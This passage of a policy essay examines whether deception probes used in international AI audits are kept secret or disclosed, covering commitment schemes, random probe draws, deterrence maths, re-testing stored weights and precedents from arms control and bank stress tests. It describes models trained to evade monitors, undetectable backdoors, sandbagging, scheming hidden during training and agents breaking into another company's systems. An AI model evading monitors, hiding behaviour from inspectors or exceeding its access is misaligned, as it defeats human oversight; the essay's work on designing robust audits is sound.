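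The theorem doesn't cover non-linear probes, because their average score need not equal the score of the average activation. Suppose an activation is a single number that is always 0 for honest answers and is −1 or 1 equally often for deceptive ones. Both averages are 0, so a linear probe trained on these examples gives every answer the same score. A non-linear probe that measures the distance from 0 separates the two classes perfectly. A linear score can still help, since flagging every answer whose activation exceeds 0.5 catches half the deceptive answers and no honest ones. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits a probe's average loss, not its detection rate at a particular threshold.

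The theorem also gives a developer no guarantee about examples it hasn't seen. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that averages equalised on one sample need not be equal on another. A secret concept dataset could therefore still help inspectors. Averages that are equal overall can also differ within groups. The researchers used the method from *LEACE* to remove signs of a chest tube from a model's representations of X-rays, but could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. Inspectors could likewise compare honest and deceptive answers on one topic at a time.

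Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved a stronger result for a narrower case in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They studied backdoors, hidden mechanisms that let someone with a secret key change a classifier's output by slightly altering its input. They first showed that any classifier can be backdoored so that someone who can query the model, but can't see its weights, can't feasibly find even one input on which the original and backdoored versions differ. Their second result is that a backdoor can also be hidden from someone who has the weights and the training data, but they proved this only for two simple kinds of model, one based on random Fourier features and one a random neural network with a single hidden layer. Both results assume that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

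Neither result shows that a developer could hide a backdoor in a large language model from inspectors who have its weights. If someone extended the second result to such models, no probe, secret or public, could reliably find the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues also discuss a defence that adds random noise to each input to disrupt a backdoor without finding it. Secrecy could still help there, because an attacker who knows the size or type of the noise in advance can design the backdoor to survive it.

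The experimental evidence supports a narrower claim. *Neural Chameleons* (McGuinness, Serrano and colleagues, 2025) found that a model trained to evade some monitors can also evade others it did not see in training, when the prompt names the concept being monitored. In an international audit, the developer would get much the same information from the public norm.

### Why a guess may miss

People who favour secrecy can reply that deception takes different forms. A probe trained on one kind of lie often works badly on another, so two sensible deception probes may measure different things, and a developer that prepares for one may still fail the other.

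Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested this with Liars' Bench, whose creators had found that existing detectors systematically fail on some types of lie. They trained probes on four language models, using answers the models gave when prompted to be truthful or to deceive. With the most data and the deepest access to the models, the probes reached an average AUC of 0.99 on lies of that kind and 0.67 on other kinds. They did no better than chance in one setting, where the user's request put the model under pressure and it gave a different answer than in neutral conditions (AUCs of 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral). More training data made transfer to other kinds of lie slightly worse on average, so a developer can't count on a bigger dataset of the same kind to improve its guess.

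*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports even worse transfer between datasets. Probes trained on RepE, which contrasts instructions to be honest with instructions to be dishonest, had AUCs between 0.147 and 0.753 on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts its own stated beliefs. Where the AUC is below 0.5, a developer that lowered the score of a stand-in probe might even raise the score of the secret one. Retraining at the layer that best suited the new data did not help, which is further evidence that keeping the layer secret protects little and that keeping the dataset secret may protect a lot.

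Probes can fail even when the activations contain the information they need. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), probes trained on other data reached AUCs of 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading scenarios and 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Probes trained directly on those tasks reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. The probes trained on other data had learned directions that did not carry over to these tasks.

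Von Klinski and colleagues show how far published recipes can disagree on a single task. They asked models factual questions while the models played characters such as conspiracy theorists or medieval physicians, then placed a true answer and a false one after the same role instruction. A second test set honesty against obedience. It asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, for example, and compared "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. On Llama-3.3-70B, six of the published probes scored as follows:

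| What the probe's training examples contrast | AUC, same role | AUC, honesty against obedience |
|---|---|---|
| True and false answers to the same user | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements about cities and translations | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Characters with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Facts stated after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.438 | 0.170 |
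| "Yes" and "no" after the question whether the model just lied | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| "Yes" and "no" after the question whether it is a helpful AI | 0.325 | 0.046 |

A developer that picked the wrong recipe for its stand-in probe could badly misjudge how the secret probe would score its model. But the probes built from all six recipes erred in the same direction on the second test, apparently because they had learned from their training examples to treat disobedience as a sign of dishonesty. A secret probe built from any of these recipes would have the same weakness, and the developer could predict it.

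Probes can also transfer well. *Rift* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.873 within one family of models when the method used to make a model lie changed between training and testing. A probe trained only on English lies reached 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on ordinary true and false statements were close to chance on sycophantic lies, at about 0.55, but a single probe trained on every kind of text together worked well on all of them. A developer that combined the public datasets might therefore get a stand-in that resembles many possible secret probes.

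Poor transfer is also a problem for the inspectors, and possibly a bigger one. The developer knows exactly what forbidden behaviour its model has and can collect examples of it, while the inspectors have to guess what form it will take. If their secret probe doesn't respond to that behaviour, the developer has nothing to evade. If the probe is linear and scores forbidden answers higher on average, its direction must have a positive cosine with the difference between the average forbidden and average innocent activations, which the developer can calculate from its own examples. The cosine could still be small, but a well-informed developer would probably guess the probe's direction better than low transfer scores between general-purpose datasets suggest.

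An unusual dataset would help inspectors most if it also made the probe more accurate. Von Klinski and colleagues built one by adding questions with prompts that instruct the model to answer incorrectly. Their new probe scored 0.976 on the role-play test and 1.000 on the obedience test, better than any of the published probes they had rebuilt. If inspectors had found this improvement first and kept it secret, a developer working from the older methods would probably have prepared for a different and weaker probe. Now that the method is public, inspectors would need another improvement that outsiders haven't found.

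## The view that probes should be chosen or trained after the weights are submitted

A developer cannot train a model to evade a specific probe before inspectors have chosen it. Some people therefore want developers to fix the weights before inspectors choose or train their probes, instead of relying on lasting secrecy. There would be no probe design to steal during the developer's training, and a leak after the verdict could not affect that audit. The arrangement would also deal with drift, because inspectors would fit each probe to the weights under inspection.

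Research on a different kind of audit supports submitting the weights first. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, studied schemes in which a company proves that a private model meets a standard, such as accuracy or fairness, without showing the model to the auditor. They found that a company that knew the audit data in advance could get a model certified as over 99% accurate when it scored below 30% on fresh data of the same kind. Six of the nine published schemes they reviewed were at least partly vulnerable, judged mainly by whether the company had to fix its model before it saw the data. They also proved that a model that passes will meet the standard on fresh data, within a small margin of error, if the test data are independent of the model and its training data. Their main experiments used decision trees, with only preliminary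 results for neural networks, but the proof doesn't depend on the type of model.

### From commitment to verdict

The developer first commits to its weights by feeding them and a random number into a cryptographic function and giving the inspectors the short string it outputs. Luck and colleagues require this string to reveal nothing about the weights (hiding) and to make it infeasible for the developer to later produce different weights that match it (binding). The technique is standard and takes little computation, but current audits often omit it. Luck and colleagues write that when one company audits another's model, the provider typically sees the audit dataset, and nothing ensures that the provider has finished training first.

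A random draw then selects the concepts, layers and architectures. *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for checking that a provider trained a model as it claims, shows how to make a draw that neither side can steer. In simplified form,

seed = H(commitment, beacon value)

where H is a cryptographic hash function and the beacon value is a random number that a public source releases only after the developer has lodged the commitment. The developer can't know the seed while it can still change the weights, and the inspectors can't pick a favourite probe. Public beacons exist, but using one to draw probes is only a proposal. A list of 20 concepts, 80 layers and three architectures would give 4,800 combinations, although the real variety would be much smaller because neighbouring layers produce similar probes.

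Next, inspectors train the probes on the submitted weights. Researchers do this routinely with open models, and it needs little data. With 100 labelled transcripts and access to one hidden layer, Goyal and colleagues achieved an AUC of 0.92 in detecting lies of the kind they had trained on, and with 3,000 transcripts they reached 0.98. Their transcripts came from the audited models, so inspectors using this method would have to run the submitted model many times before training the probes.

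Outsiders rarely get that much access to a company's unreleased models. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices conducting the only external investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigators had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

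To set the thresholds, inspectors run the finished probes on reference responses that they know to be innocent. These should preferably come from the submitted model, since scores from another model may lie on a different scale. Luck and colleagues use a standard bound for the chance that a rate measured on n fresh samples is wrong by more than δ:

2e^(−2nδ²)

With 10,000 samples, the chance of an error above two percentage points is less than 0.001, and 40,000 samples give the same guarantee for errors above one point. The bound overstates the likely error when rates are low. For example, a probe with a true false-alarm rate of 1% would flag about 100 of 10,000 innocent responses, give or take 10, which is precise enough for most purposes.

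To reach a verdict, the inspectors run the probes on responses to test prompts and compare the share flagged with a limit, t. Under the rule that Luck and colleagues propose, the model passes if the measured share is at most t + δ, and a pass gives strong assurance that the true share is at most t + 2δ. With a limit of 5% and δ of 2%, a model could pass at 7%, and inspectors could be fairly sure that the true share was no higher than 9%. That share includes only responses that the probe flags, so it does not measure violations that the probe misses.

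If the developer operates the model during the test, inspectors should release the prompts gradually. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) points out that a company can manipulate an audit more easily when it knows every question before answering any. Inspectors also need to know that each response belongs to the prompt they sent. Goyal and colleagues tested this on small classifiers, where a dishonest developer sometimes reported the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the model's final prediction detected the substitution no better than chance. Access to all the hidden layers raised the average AUC by about 0.2.

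The last step, checking that the deployed model matches the commitment, has the least ready technology. Luck and colleagues describe a cryptographic method in which the provider attaches a zero-knowledge proof to each answer. The proof shows that the committed model produced the answer and reveals nothing else about the model. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a related system, ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to its weights and training data and auditors later request any calculation on them, such as a probe score. But *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) notes that cryptographic audits typically need the provider's active cooperation and can require a lot of computation.

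Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggested using secure hardware to confirm that the same weights and code run in the evaluation and in deployment. They expected minimal versions to be available soon, but doubted that existing AI chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

### Random selection, inspector training and late design

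Drawing probes at random, having inspectors train them, and designing them only after the developer has submitted the weights are separate measures that protect against different things, though people often treat them as one.

Suppose inspectors publish a pool of 100 finished probes and draw ten of them at random after submission. If the developer's model can pass 90 of the 100, the chance that all ten come from those 90 is about 33%, so the audit catches the model about 67% of the time. Running all 100 probes would catch it every time. A random draw saves work and limits false alarms, but it detects nothing that the full pool would miss, and a model that passes all 100 probes will pass any draw. Drawing at random can also reassure the inspected state that nobody chose the probes to embarrass it.

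When inspectors train the probes themselves on the submitted weights, the probes can't be out of date, and the developer can't supply a faulty one or choose examples that would produce one. But a developer that has the recipe and the dataset can still do the same training before it submits the weights.

If the probe is designed late, inspectors write the concept dataset after the developer has committed to the weights. The dataset cannot leak before then, but the developer might still guess what it will contain. How much a new probe finds that an old one misses would have to be tested by experiment. Late design also gives inspectors the least time to test their own work, and a hurried dataset can easily contain the sort of flaw that made Jayabahu's probe track the expected answer instead of the truth. Inspectors could prepare and test several datasets in advance and draw one after submission,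 but they would then have to keep those datasets secret.

### What several probes add

Suppose one probe catches a violating model with probability 0.2. This is a rate per model, not per response. If k such probes succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of them catches the model is

1 − (1 − 0.2)^k

which is 0.67 for five probes and 0.89 for ten. If all the probes succeed or fail together, it stays at 0.2 however many the inspectors use. In between, suppose that ten probes share a common fate for half of all violating models and are independent for the other half. They would catch about 55%.

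Probes are unlikely to fail independently when the developer is trying to make all of them fail. They can also share a weakness without any such effort. For example, six published lie detectors mistook disobedience for dishonesty. Ten probes for one concept, each reading a different layer, would probably add much less than ten probes trained on datasets about different forms of the forbidden behaviour. Inspectors could estimate how much the probes' failures overlap by deliberately training some models to break the norm and counting how often the probes miss the same models.

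More probes also mean more false alarms. If each of ten independent probes wrongly flags a compliant model 1% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 9.6%. Requiring two alarms before inspectors act would cut the false-alarm rate to 0.4% but also lower the detection rate from 0.89 to 0.62, which looks like a good tradeoff.

### How likely detection has to be

An audit need not catch every violation in order to deter. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, models arms control as a contest between an inspector and a state that breaks the rules if it expects to benefit. Let g be the state's gain from an undetected violation and L its loss if inspectors catch it, and count compliance as 0. If inspectors detect a violation with probability p, the state expects (1 − p)g − pL from violating. This is negative when

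p > g/(g + L)

If g = 1 and L = 4, the detection probability must be 0.2, so a single probe of the kind described above would leave the state indifferent. If the gain and the loss are equal, the probability must be 0.5, which would take four independent probes, since three fall just short. If a government valued a forbidden capability at ten times the penalty, the probability would have to be 0.91, which is more than even ten independent probes provide.

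False alarms raise the requirement, because they make compliance less attractive. If a compliant state suffers a false alarm with probability α and each one costs it F, the condition becomes

p > (g + αF)/(g + L)

With F = 1 and the ten probes' false-alarm rate of 9.6%, p must exceed 0.22. If the probes' detections were independent, p would easily exceed this threshold. But if their detections all coincided while their false alarms did not, p would still be 0.2, and the extra probes would weaken deterrence.

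Avenhaus also finds that announcing the policy can help. When inspection is optional, a state in his model breaks the rules some of the time, because an inspector who expected compliance would skip inspection to avoid false alarms. If the inspector credibly promises to inspect every time and announces a false-alarm rate high enough for good detection, the state complies. This suits the timing approach, because an inspectorate could publish its whole procedure, including the number of probes and the false-alarm rate, before anyone knew which probes it would use.

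The relevant p is the probability of catching a developer that has prepared for the audit. Avenhaus mentions that habitual fare dodgers in Munich often recognised ticket inspectors before a check, so the planned frequency of checks overstated their risk of being caught. A detection rate measured on models that nobody had trained to pass the audit would likewise overstate the chance of catching a prepared developer.

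### Re-testing stored weights

Inspectors could also keep the submitted weights and test them again when better probes appeared. A developer would then have to worry about methods that did not exist when it submitted the model. Anti-doping authorities do this with athletes' samples. After 4,800 tests around the 2008 Beijing Games, the International Olympic Committee (IOC) selected 1,053 samples for re-analysis and had issued 62 sanctions by 24 March 2017 (IOC, 2017). For London 2012, the International Testing Agency's *Re-analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* (2022) reports 73 violations from 2,727 re-analysed samples and 31 medals withdrawn by the IOC. Most of those cases involved steroids that laboratories detected with a test for long-lasting traces, which was not available in 2012.

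The numbers for Rio 2016 are smaller. The International Testing Agency (2026) counted ten adverse findings by January, all from samples that laboratories originally reported as negative, and announced another in March. None of these figures measures how common doping was, since the authorities chose which samples to re-test partly by risk. The International Testing Agency (2023) also scheduled re-tests of Rio samples so that those from athletes who were still competing came first and could be finished before the Paris Games. Inspectors could similarly begin with models still in use.

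In one respect, stored weights are better evidence than an athlete's stored sample, because they contain the whole model. Inspectors can run new prompts and train new probes on it as often as they like. But a developer may have changed the activations that a future probe would examine, while an athlete can't change how the body breaks down a steroid. Re-testing helps only if the model still contains some sign of the violation that a new method can find.

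The penalty may also come very late. According to the International Testing Agency's *The ITA acknowledges CAS ADD decision disqualifying results of wrestler Soslan Daurov*, Daurov gave a sample on 12 August 2016 and a sports court ruled on it on 18 September 2026. Sports officials can reassign a medal after ten years, but no one can undo ten years' use of a forbidden model. Delay also weakens deterrence. If a government discounts future losses by 10% a year, a loss of 4 ten years from now counts as about 1.5 today, and the detection probability needed to deter it rises from 0.2 to 0.39. Re-testing would work best within the first year or two, while the developer still has something to lose from the model's withdrawal.

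### Updates, custody and cost

The commitment identifies one exact set of weights, but developers change their models often. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, and major changes to trigger a new review. A cryptographic fingerprint can't show whether a change is major or minor, because altering a single weight changes the whole fingerprint. Inspectors would have to re-audit every update or exempt some, and a developer could try to bring back the forbidden behaviour through an exempt update. New instructions or tools could also change a model's behaviour without changing its weights, so the commitment should cover the surrounding software as well.

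Custody is a bigger problem for weights than for urine samples, because rival states would like to steal the weights. The developer could keep the weights and leave only the commitment with the inspectors, who could use it to check the file if they asked for it years later. But the developer could say that it had lost the file, so the agreement would need to treat a missing file as a violation. Otherwise the two sides would need a storage site that both trusted. Scher and Thiergart list data centres of this kind among the mechanisms that need years of development. Storage itself is cheap, since Llama-3.3-70B takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

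Probes also need little computation. Goyal and colleagues found that making a lie-detection probe 25 times larger improved its AUC by at most 0.035. Producing and checking labelled data takes more resources, and inspectors would have to do it repeatedly, because a developer that learns the test data during one audit can prepare for them before the next. Luck and colleagues suggest gathering fresh data regularly, hiding the data cryptographically or auditing continuously on users' requests. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* describes a cryptographic method for hiding the auditor's questions from the provider.

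Developers could do some of the audit work. In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026), the model's owner carries out most of the evaluations behind a statistical claim and the auditor checks far fewer. Catching a misstatement of one percentage point would take on the order of 10,000 evaluations by the owner and about 100 by the auditor, ignoring constant factors. To use this method with probes, inspectors would have to give the developer the probe after it had committed to the weights. The current audit would be safe, since the weights could no longer change, but the inspectors would need a different probe next time.

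Delay may be harder to accept than expense. Inspectors can't start work on the probes until training ends, so the audit falls in the period when the developer most wants to release the model. If the audit takes six weeks and the developer releases a new version every month, each verdict will be about a model the developer has already replaced. Inspectors could shorten the wait by preparing datasets in advance, but then they would again have secrets to protect.

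## The view that inspected states should be able to see the methods

Even if a secret probe caught every violation, a state accused on its evidence would find it hard to defend itself. Suppose a probe flags 6% of a model's responses to ordinary requests, where inspectors expected 1%, and they report that the model deceives its users. The government says the model is honest and can publish the responses, but it can't show that the probe misclassified them, because it doesn't know which examples the inspectors used to train the probe or where they set the threshold. Other governments have to decide on sanctions, and they can't check the finding either.

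Courts have faced a smaller version of this problem. When a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis in 2013, the file included a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The company that made COMPAS would not reveal how the program weighted its inputs. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence, partly because Loomis could check the information about himself that the program had used. But the court also ruled that a score must not decide a sentence, and it required any report containing a score to include a warning to judges about the program's limits.

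People who favour secret probes can offer a similar compromise, in which an alarm only tells inspectors where to look and any accusation rests on prompts and responses that everyone can read and repeat. This answers the objection if inspectors then find forbidden behaviour. But inspectors want probes mainly for models that behave well in every test, and then the probe's score may be the only evidence.

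Secrecy also makes an inspectorate's mistakes harder to find. Von Klinski and colleagues could show that six lie detectors flagged disobedience as dishonesty only because other researchers had published how to build them. If an inspectorate had kept such a probe secret, a state might have failed an audit just because its model often overrides its users' instructions. Kupiec, in *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, makes the same complaint about bank stress tests, in which regulators estimate how much a bank would lose in a severe recession. Because regulators keep the details of their models confidential, outsiders can't verify them, and little is known about how accurate they are.

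A secret probe could also be a tool for espionage. A probe for deception and a probe for whether a model recognises the name of a classified submarine are both lists of numbers, and the host can't tell them apart by looking. Even if inspectors take away only one score per response, they could choose prompts that reveal things about the model unrelated to the norm. They could also write the concept dataset so that the probe gives one country's models worse scores. Drawing the dataset at random from a pool would reduce that risk only if the whole pool is fair.

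### What arms inspectors have to show

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets an inspected state check the inspectors' equipment. Under Part II of its Verification Annex, inspectors bring instruments from a list that the member states have approved. The inspected state may examine each instrument where the team enters the country, with inspectors present. It may exclude only instruments that don't match the approved description or lack the papers and seals that prove their origin.

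The same part of the Annex lets the inspected state keep a portion of every sample or take a duplicate, so a government accused of making a nerve agent can run its own test on the same material. The state may also watch any analysis on site. When samples go abroad, at least two designated laboratories must analyse them. The state's written comments are annexed to the final report.

Warhead verification is closer to a probe audit, because both sides have something to hide. In a project that began in 2007, Britain and Norway built a device that measures gamma rays from a closed container and shows only a green or red light, depending on whether the contents match weapons-grade plutonium. The host must be sure that the device is safe and reveals no design secrets, which specialists call certification. The inspectors must be sure that the device gives true readings and that the host hasn't tampered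 with it, which they call authentication. Each side's check can interfere with the other's. For example, once the device has measured a real warhead, the host won't let the inspectors take the device home, in case it has stored secret information. One solution is for both sides to design the device together and build several identical copies. The inspectors then pick at random which copy to use and which to take apart.

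Some of this carries over to probes. Member states could approve the program that runs them, and the host could check its cryptographic fingerprint on arrival, which is a stricter test of identity than any seal. Duplicate samples are also easier, since weights can be copied exactly. But examining a probe might let a state change what the probe measures, which examining a chemical detector doesn't. Random selection among copies fails for a related reason. One copy of a probe contains everything a developer needs to defeat the rest, whereas taking apart one copy of a detector shows how all of them work but doesn't help the host.

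A probe consists of a program that multiplies and adds, and a list of weights w. In arms-control terms, the program is the instrument, and inspectors could disclose it without much loss. The weights are closer to an answer key, and chemical inspectors have nothing quite like them. The precedents therefore support letting a state examine the program in advance and repeat the analysis later, but they don't show that it should see the weights before it hands in the model.

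### When secrecy also deters good conduct

Besides the concerns about fairness and trust, economists have found another drawback of secrecy, even when the regulator is honest and competent. Leitner and Williams (2020), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, ask whether regulators should show banks the models behind their stress tests. Daniel Tarullo, a former governor of the US Federal Reserve, had argued in 2016 that "full disclosure would permit firms to game the system". Banks had complained that under secrecy their best efforts could still end in an unexpected and costly failure.

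In the model of Leitner and Williams, a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. The bank knows ω, what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis. The regulator has only a noisy estimate of it, s, which is the output of its own model. A bank that holds the safe asset always passes. One that holds the risky asset passes if s reaches a pass mark, which the bank knows in advance. Otherwise it has to switch to the safe asset and bear a cost c. If u(ω) is the bank's gain from the risky asset and p its chance of passing, it takes the risk when

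p·u(ω) − (1 − p)·c ≥ 0

If the regulator reveals s, the bank knows whether the asset will pass, so p is either 1 or 0. The bank can then game the test by buying any risky asset that will pass, even one it knows would do badly in a crisis. If s is secret, p depends on how good the asset is, and the bank buys only when ω is high enough. Secrecy therefore stops some bad investments. But the bank becomes more cautious as the pass mark or the cost of failing rises, and it may turn down assets that would have been good for society.

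The functions that Leitner and Williams use for one of their charts give a feel for the sizes. Society gains ω − 0.5 from the risky asset, so it wants the bank to buy only when ω is above 0.5. If every value of ω between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the results are as follows:

| Does the bank know s? | Pass mark | Cost of failing | When the bank tries the risky asset | Average gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
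| Yes | 0.50 | Any | Whenever it will pass | 0.042 |
| No | 0.50 | 1 | ω above about 0.5 | 0.083 |
| No | 0.50 | 5 | Never | 0 |
| No | 0.17 | 5 | ω above about 0.5 | 0.115 |

Secrecy doubles the gain when the penalty is moderate. If the penalty is heavy and the pass mark stays the same, secrecy deters the bank from investing in the risky asset at all, and disclosure would be better. Making the test easier solves this problem, because the heavy penalty still deters bad investments. The paper's first main result is that a regulator that can set the pass mark freely always does better with full secrecy than with full disclosure.

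There are two important exceptions. First, a regulator may do better still by revealing a little, such as whether s is above some cutoff. A low message makes the bank more careful, but a high one lets it game the test. According to Leitner and Williams (2023), the version published in the *Journal of Finance*, some disclosure may help if banks have a strong appetite for risk or if capital shortfalls do little damage. Second, if the regulator has to apply one pass mark to very different banks, full disclosure is better than full secrecy, since a mark that suits one bank will be too harsh or too lenient for another.

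In a probe audit, the risky asset might be a training method that makes a model much better at vaccine research. The developer knows that the method doesn't help with weapons but fears that a secret probe will flag the model. If the developer gains 1 by using the method and passing the audit, and loses 4 by using it and failing, it will use the method only if the chance of passing is at least 4/5. A probe that wrongly flags one such model in four would therefore stop the work. Inspectors could relax the limit on flagged responses, as the first result suggests, and rely on the penalty. But a treaty would probably set one limit for every state, however different their models, and Leitner and Williams favour disclosure in that situation.

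The model also makes disclosure look safer than it would be in an interpretability audit, because a bank that learns s can't change it, whereas a developer that learns a probe can train against it. On the other hand, the regulator in the model has no reason to cheat and keeps its promises, including a promise to fail some banks that it believes to be sound. An inspected state would not assume this of its inspectors.

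### What the Federal Reserve decided

The Federal Reserve has steadily disclosed more about its stress-test models. Until 2018 it gave only a broad description of them, according to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), a summary of the same research. From 2019 it released certain equations and key variables and showed how the models treated hypothetical loan portfolios. Leitner and Williams warned that even those illustrations could lead banks to hold similar assets.

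In November 2025 the Federal Reserve Board (2025) invited public comment on its stress test models and proposed a rule requiring fuller disclosure. American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models* reports that Stephen Miran, a Board governor, called the test "obscure since inception" and said it had not yet faced the scrutiny that disclosure would bring. The Board adopted the reforms by six votes to one on 30 September 2026, according to *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026). It will now ask for comments every year on the test scenarios and on major changes to the models.

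Michael Barr voted against. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* reports that he feared the country would come to rely on a test that lacked credibility and no longer showed whether the largest banks had enough capital. It is too early to say whether he is right, because the Board will not start averaging two years' results, the other main change, until 2028.

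The decision suggests that secrecy is hard to sustain, though it doesn't refute the case for it. 鲍 reports in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* that industry groups sued the Federal Reserve in December 2024 for more transparency and a say in the rules. Hill (2026) reports in *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul* that they told the court on 3 December 2026 that they were dropping the case. An inspected state's objections would presumably carry more weight than a bank's, because a state can refuse to sign a treaty or withdraw from one, while a bank can't leave the country's banking system over a test it dislikes.

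### Showing part of the method

Inspectors can disclose part of a test and keep the rest secret. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues want a test's design to be public and its content to be private. The design is what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. The content is the questions, the answer key and the rules that turn answers into a score.

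People who hold this view use the SAT, the American university entrance test, as their model. The College Board keeps the questions confidential but publishes test specifications and studies of how well scores predict later grades for different groups of students. Similarly, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology often keeps the images from its face-recognition tests secret even after a test ends, but reports each product's errors, including differences between demographic groups.

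Public design for a probe would mean publishing the norm, the definition of a violation and validation results, such as detection and false-alarm rates on models whose behaviour is known. Rates for each language would be especially useful to a state whose model rarely works in English. The concept dataset, the layer, the threshold and the seed would stay private. Truong and colleagues would also keep scoring thresholds private, but they ask for open scoring criteria, so the boundary isn't entirely clear.

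Advocates of full openness reply that any hidden part can conceal bias and that test makers should handle leaks by constantly adding new material. Truong and colleagues partly agree, and say that private content needs regular replacement anyway. For an accused state, though, the main problem with a public design is that it shows only that the method usually works. A probe with a 1% false-alarm rate across fifty known models could still be wrong about the fifty-first, and the state would have no way to show the error.

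A dispute in the United States concerns AI tests whose design is hidden as well. On 4 August 2026 Axios reported that the White House would not publish its updated framework for voluntary tests of advanced AI models. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, objected that outsiders would not know the criteria, the companies covered or the evaluators. It argued that nobody could then check the results, and that people might suspect a company had passed because of its political connections, or failed for lack of them. The institute accepts secrecy for details that could help someone mount a cyberattack, but wants it narrowly targeted.

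The institute's complaint is about what the public can see. By its account, the tested companies apparently know what the evaluators look for, so they could contest a finding even if nobody else could follow the dispute. Secret probes would withhold that knowledge from the inspected party as well. The inspectorate could satisfy most of the institute's demands by publishing its criteria and validation studies, and the accused state would still be unable to examine the probe.

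#### Disclosure after the verdict

Inspectors could answer the accused state more directly by revealing the probe after they have used it. Before the audit, they would commit cryptographically to the dataset, the probe's weights and the threshold, just as the developer commits to the model. After the verdict, they would reveal all three. The state could check them against the commitment, and a match would prove that nobody had adjusted the threshold to produce a failure. It could then rerun the probe, look for mislabelled examples and show other governments any mistake it found. If inspectors train the probe after the developer submits the model, they would commit to the dataset and training procedure first, then to the finished probe before scoring the test responses.

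Disclosing the probes would weaken later audits but not the current one, because the weights under audit can no longer change. An inspectorate that used ten probes on each of 12 models a year, and disclosed them all, would need 120 new ones every year, and developers would learn more from each disclosure about how it writes them. The inspectorate also couldn't publish examples of forbidden weapons work, so in some of the most serious cases the state would see only an edited dataset.

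Inspectors might keep more of their probes secret by disclosing only those that led to an accusation. But a developer could then submit a model it expected to fail, just to obtain the probe, unless failing carried a heavy penalty. Nobody would examine the probes behind a pass, either, although a rival government might distrust a pass as much as the accused state distrusts a failure.

#### Review panels and accredited inspectors

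Alternatively, a third party could see what the accused state can't. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary who would see the whole evaluation, verify facts for each side and pass on only what the other side needs. They expect political difficulties, since a developer would have to give up some control and both sides would have to trust the intermediary. For probes, the accused state and the inspectorate might each choose one member of a panel and agree on a third. The panel could examine the dataset, rerun the probe and report whether the finding holds.

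British courts have long dealt with a similar problem. In some national-security cases, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees secret evidence and challenges it on behalf of a person who may not see it. Once the advocate has seen the evidence, the two can generally no longer discuss the case freely. In 2009 the House of Lords ruled that people under control orders, which restricted the movements of terrorism suspects, must be told enough about the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions. A similar rule would suit a probe audit. The inspectorate could tell the state which kind of behaviour the probe flagged and on which responses, without revealing the examples behind the probe.

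Keeping the developer involved also has a practical benefit. Bucknall and colleagues quote the AI company Anthropic, which said after one outside audit that it could have helped the evaluators find worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. They respond that evaluators could get much of the same benefit from deeper access to the model. They accept that evaluators might have to rediscover things the developer already knows, but think the independence may be worth it. When the developer may be cheating, independence seems more valuable than the developer's help.

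Bucknall and colleagues also propose that an official body accredit evaluators. This would reassure outsiders that the inspectors are competent without disclosing each probe, but it wouldn't help a state contest a particular result. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group of leading AI developers, found that few organisations could carry out rigorous and secure outside assessments of frontier models. It also noted a lack of technical standards for testing the models' capabilities. An accreditation body would therefore first have to decide what counts as a competent probe audit.

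### Publishing the probes and inspecting the training

Opponents of secrecy can also propose an alternative in which inspectors publish their probes, the treaty forbids developers to train against them, and inspectors check the training records. An accusation would then rest on evidence everyone can understand. For example, if the training code subtracts a probe's score from the model's reward, the accused state can explain or dispute that line of code, and other governments can judge the explanation.

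Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026) makes the fullest case for inspections of this kind, though for a different purpose. Apollo, an AI safety organisation that hopes to carry out such assessments itself, worries about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals. It argues that a model might show signs of scheming partway through training and hide them by the end, so outsiders should examine the training as well as the finished model.

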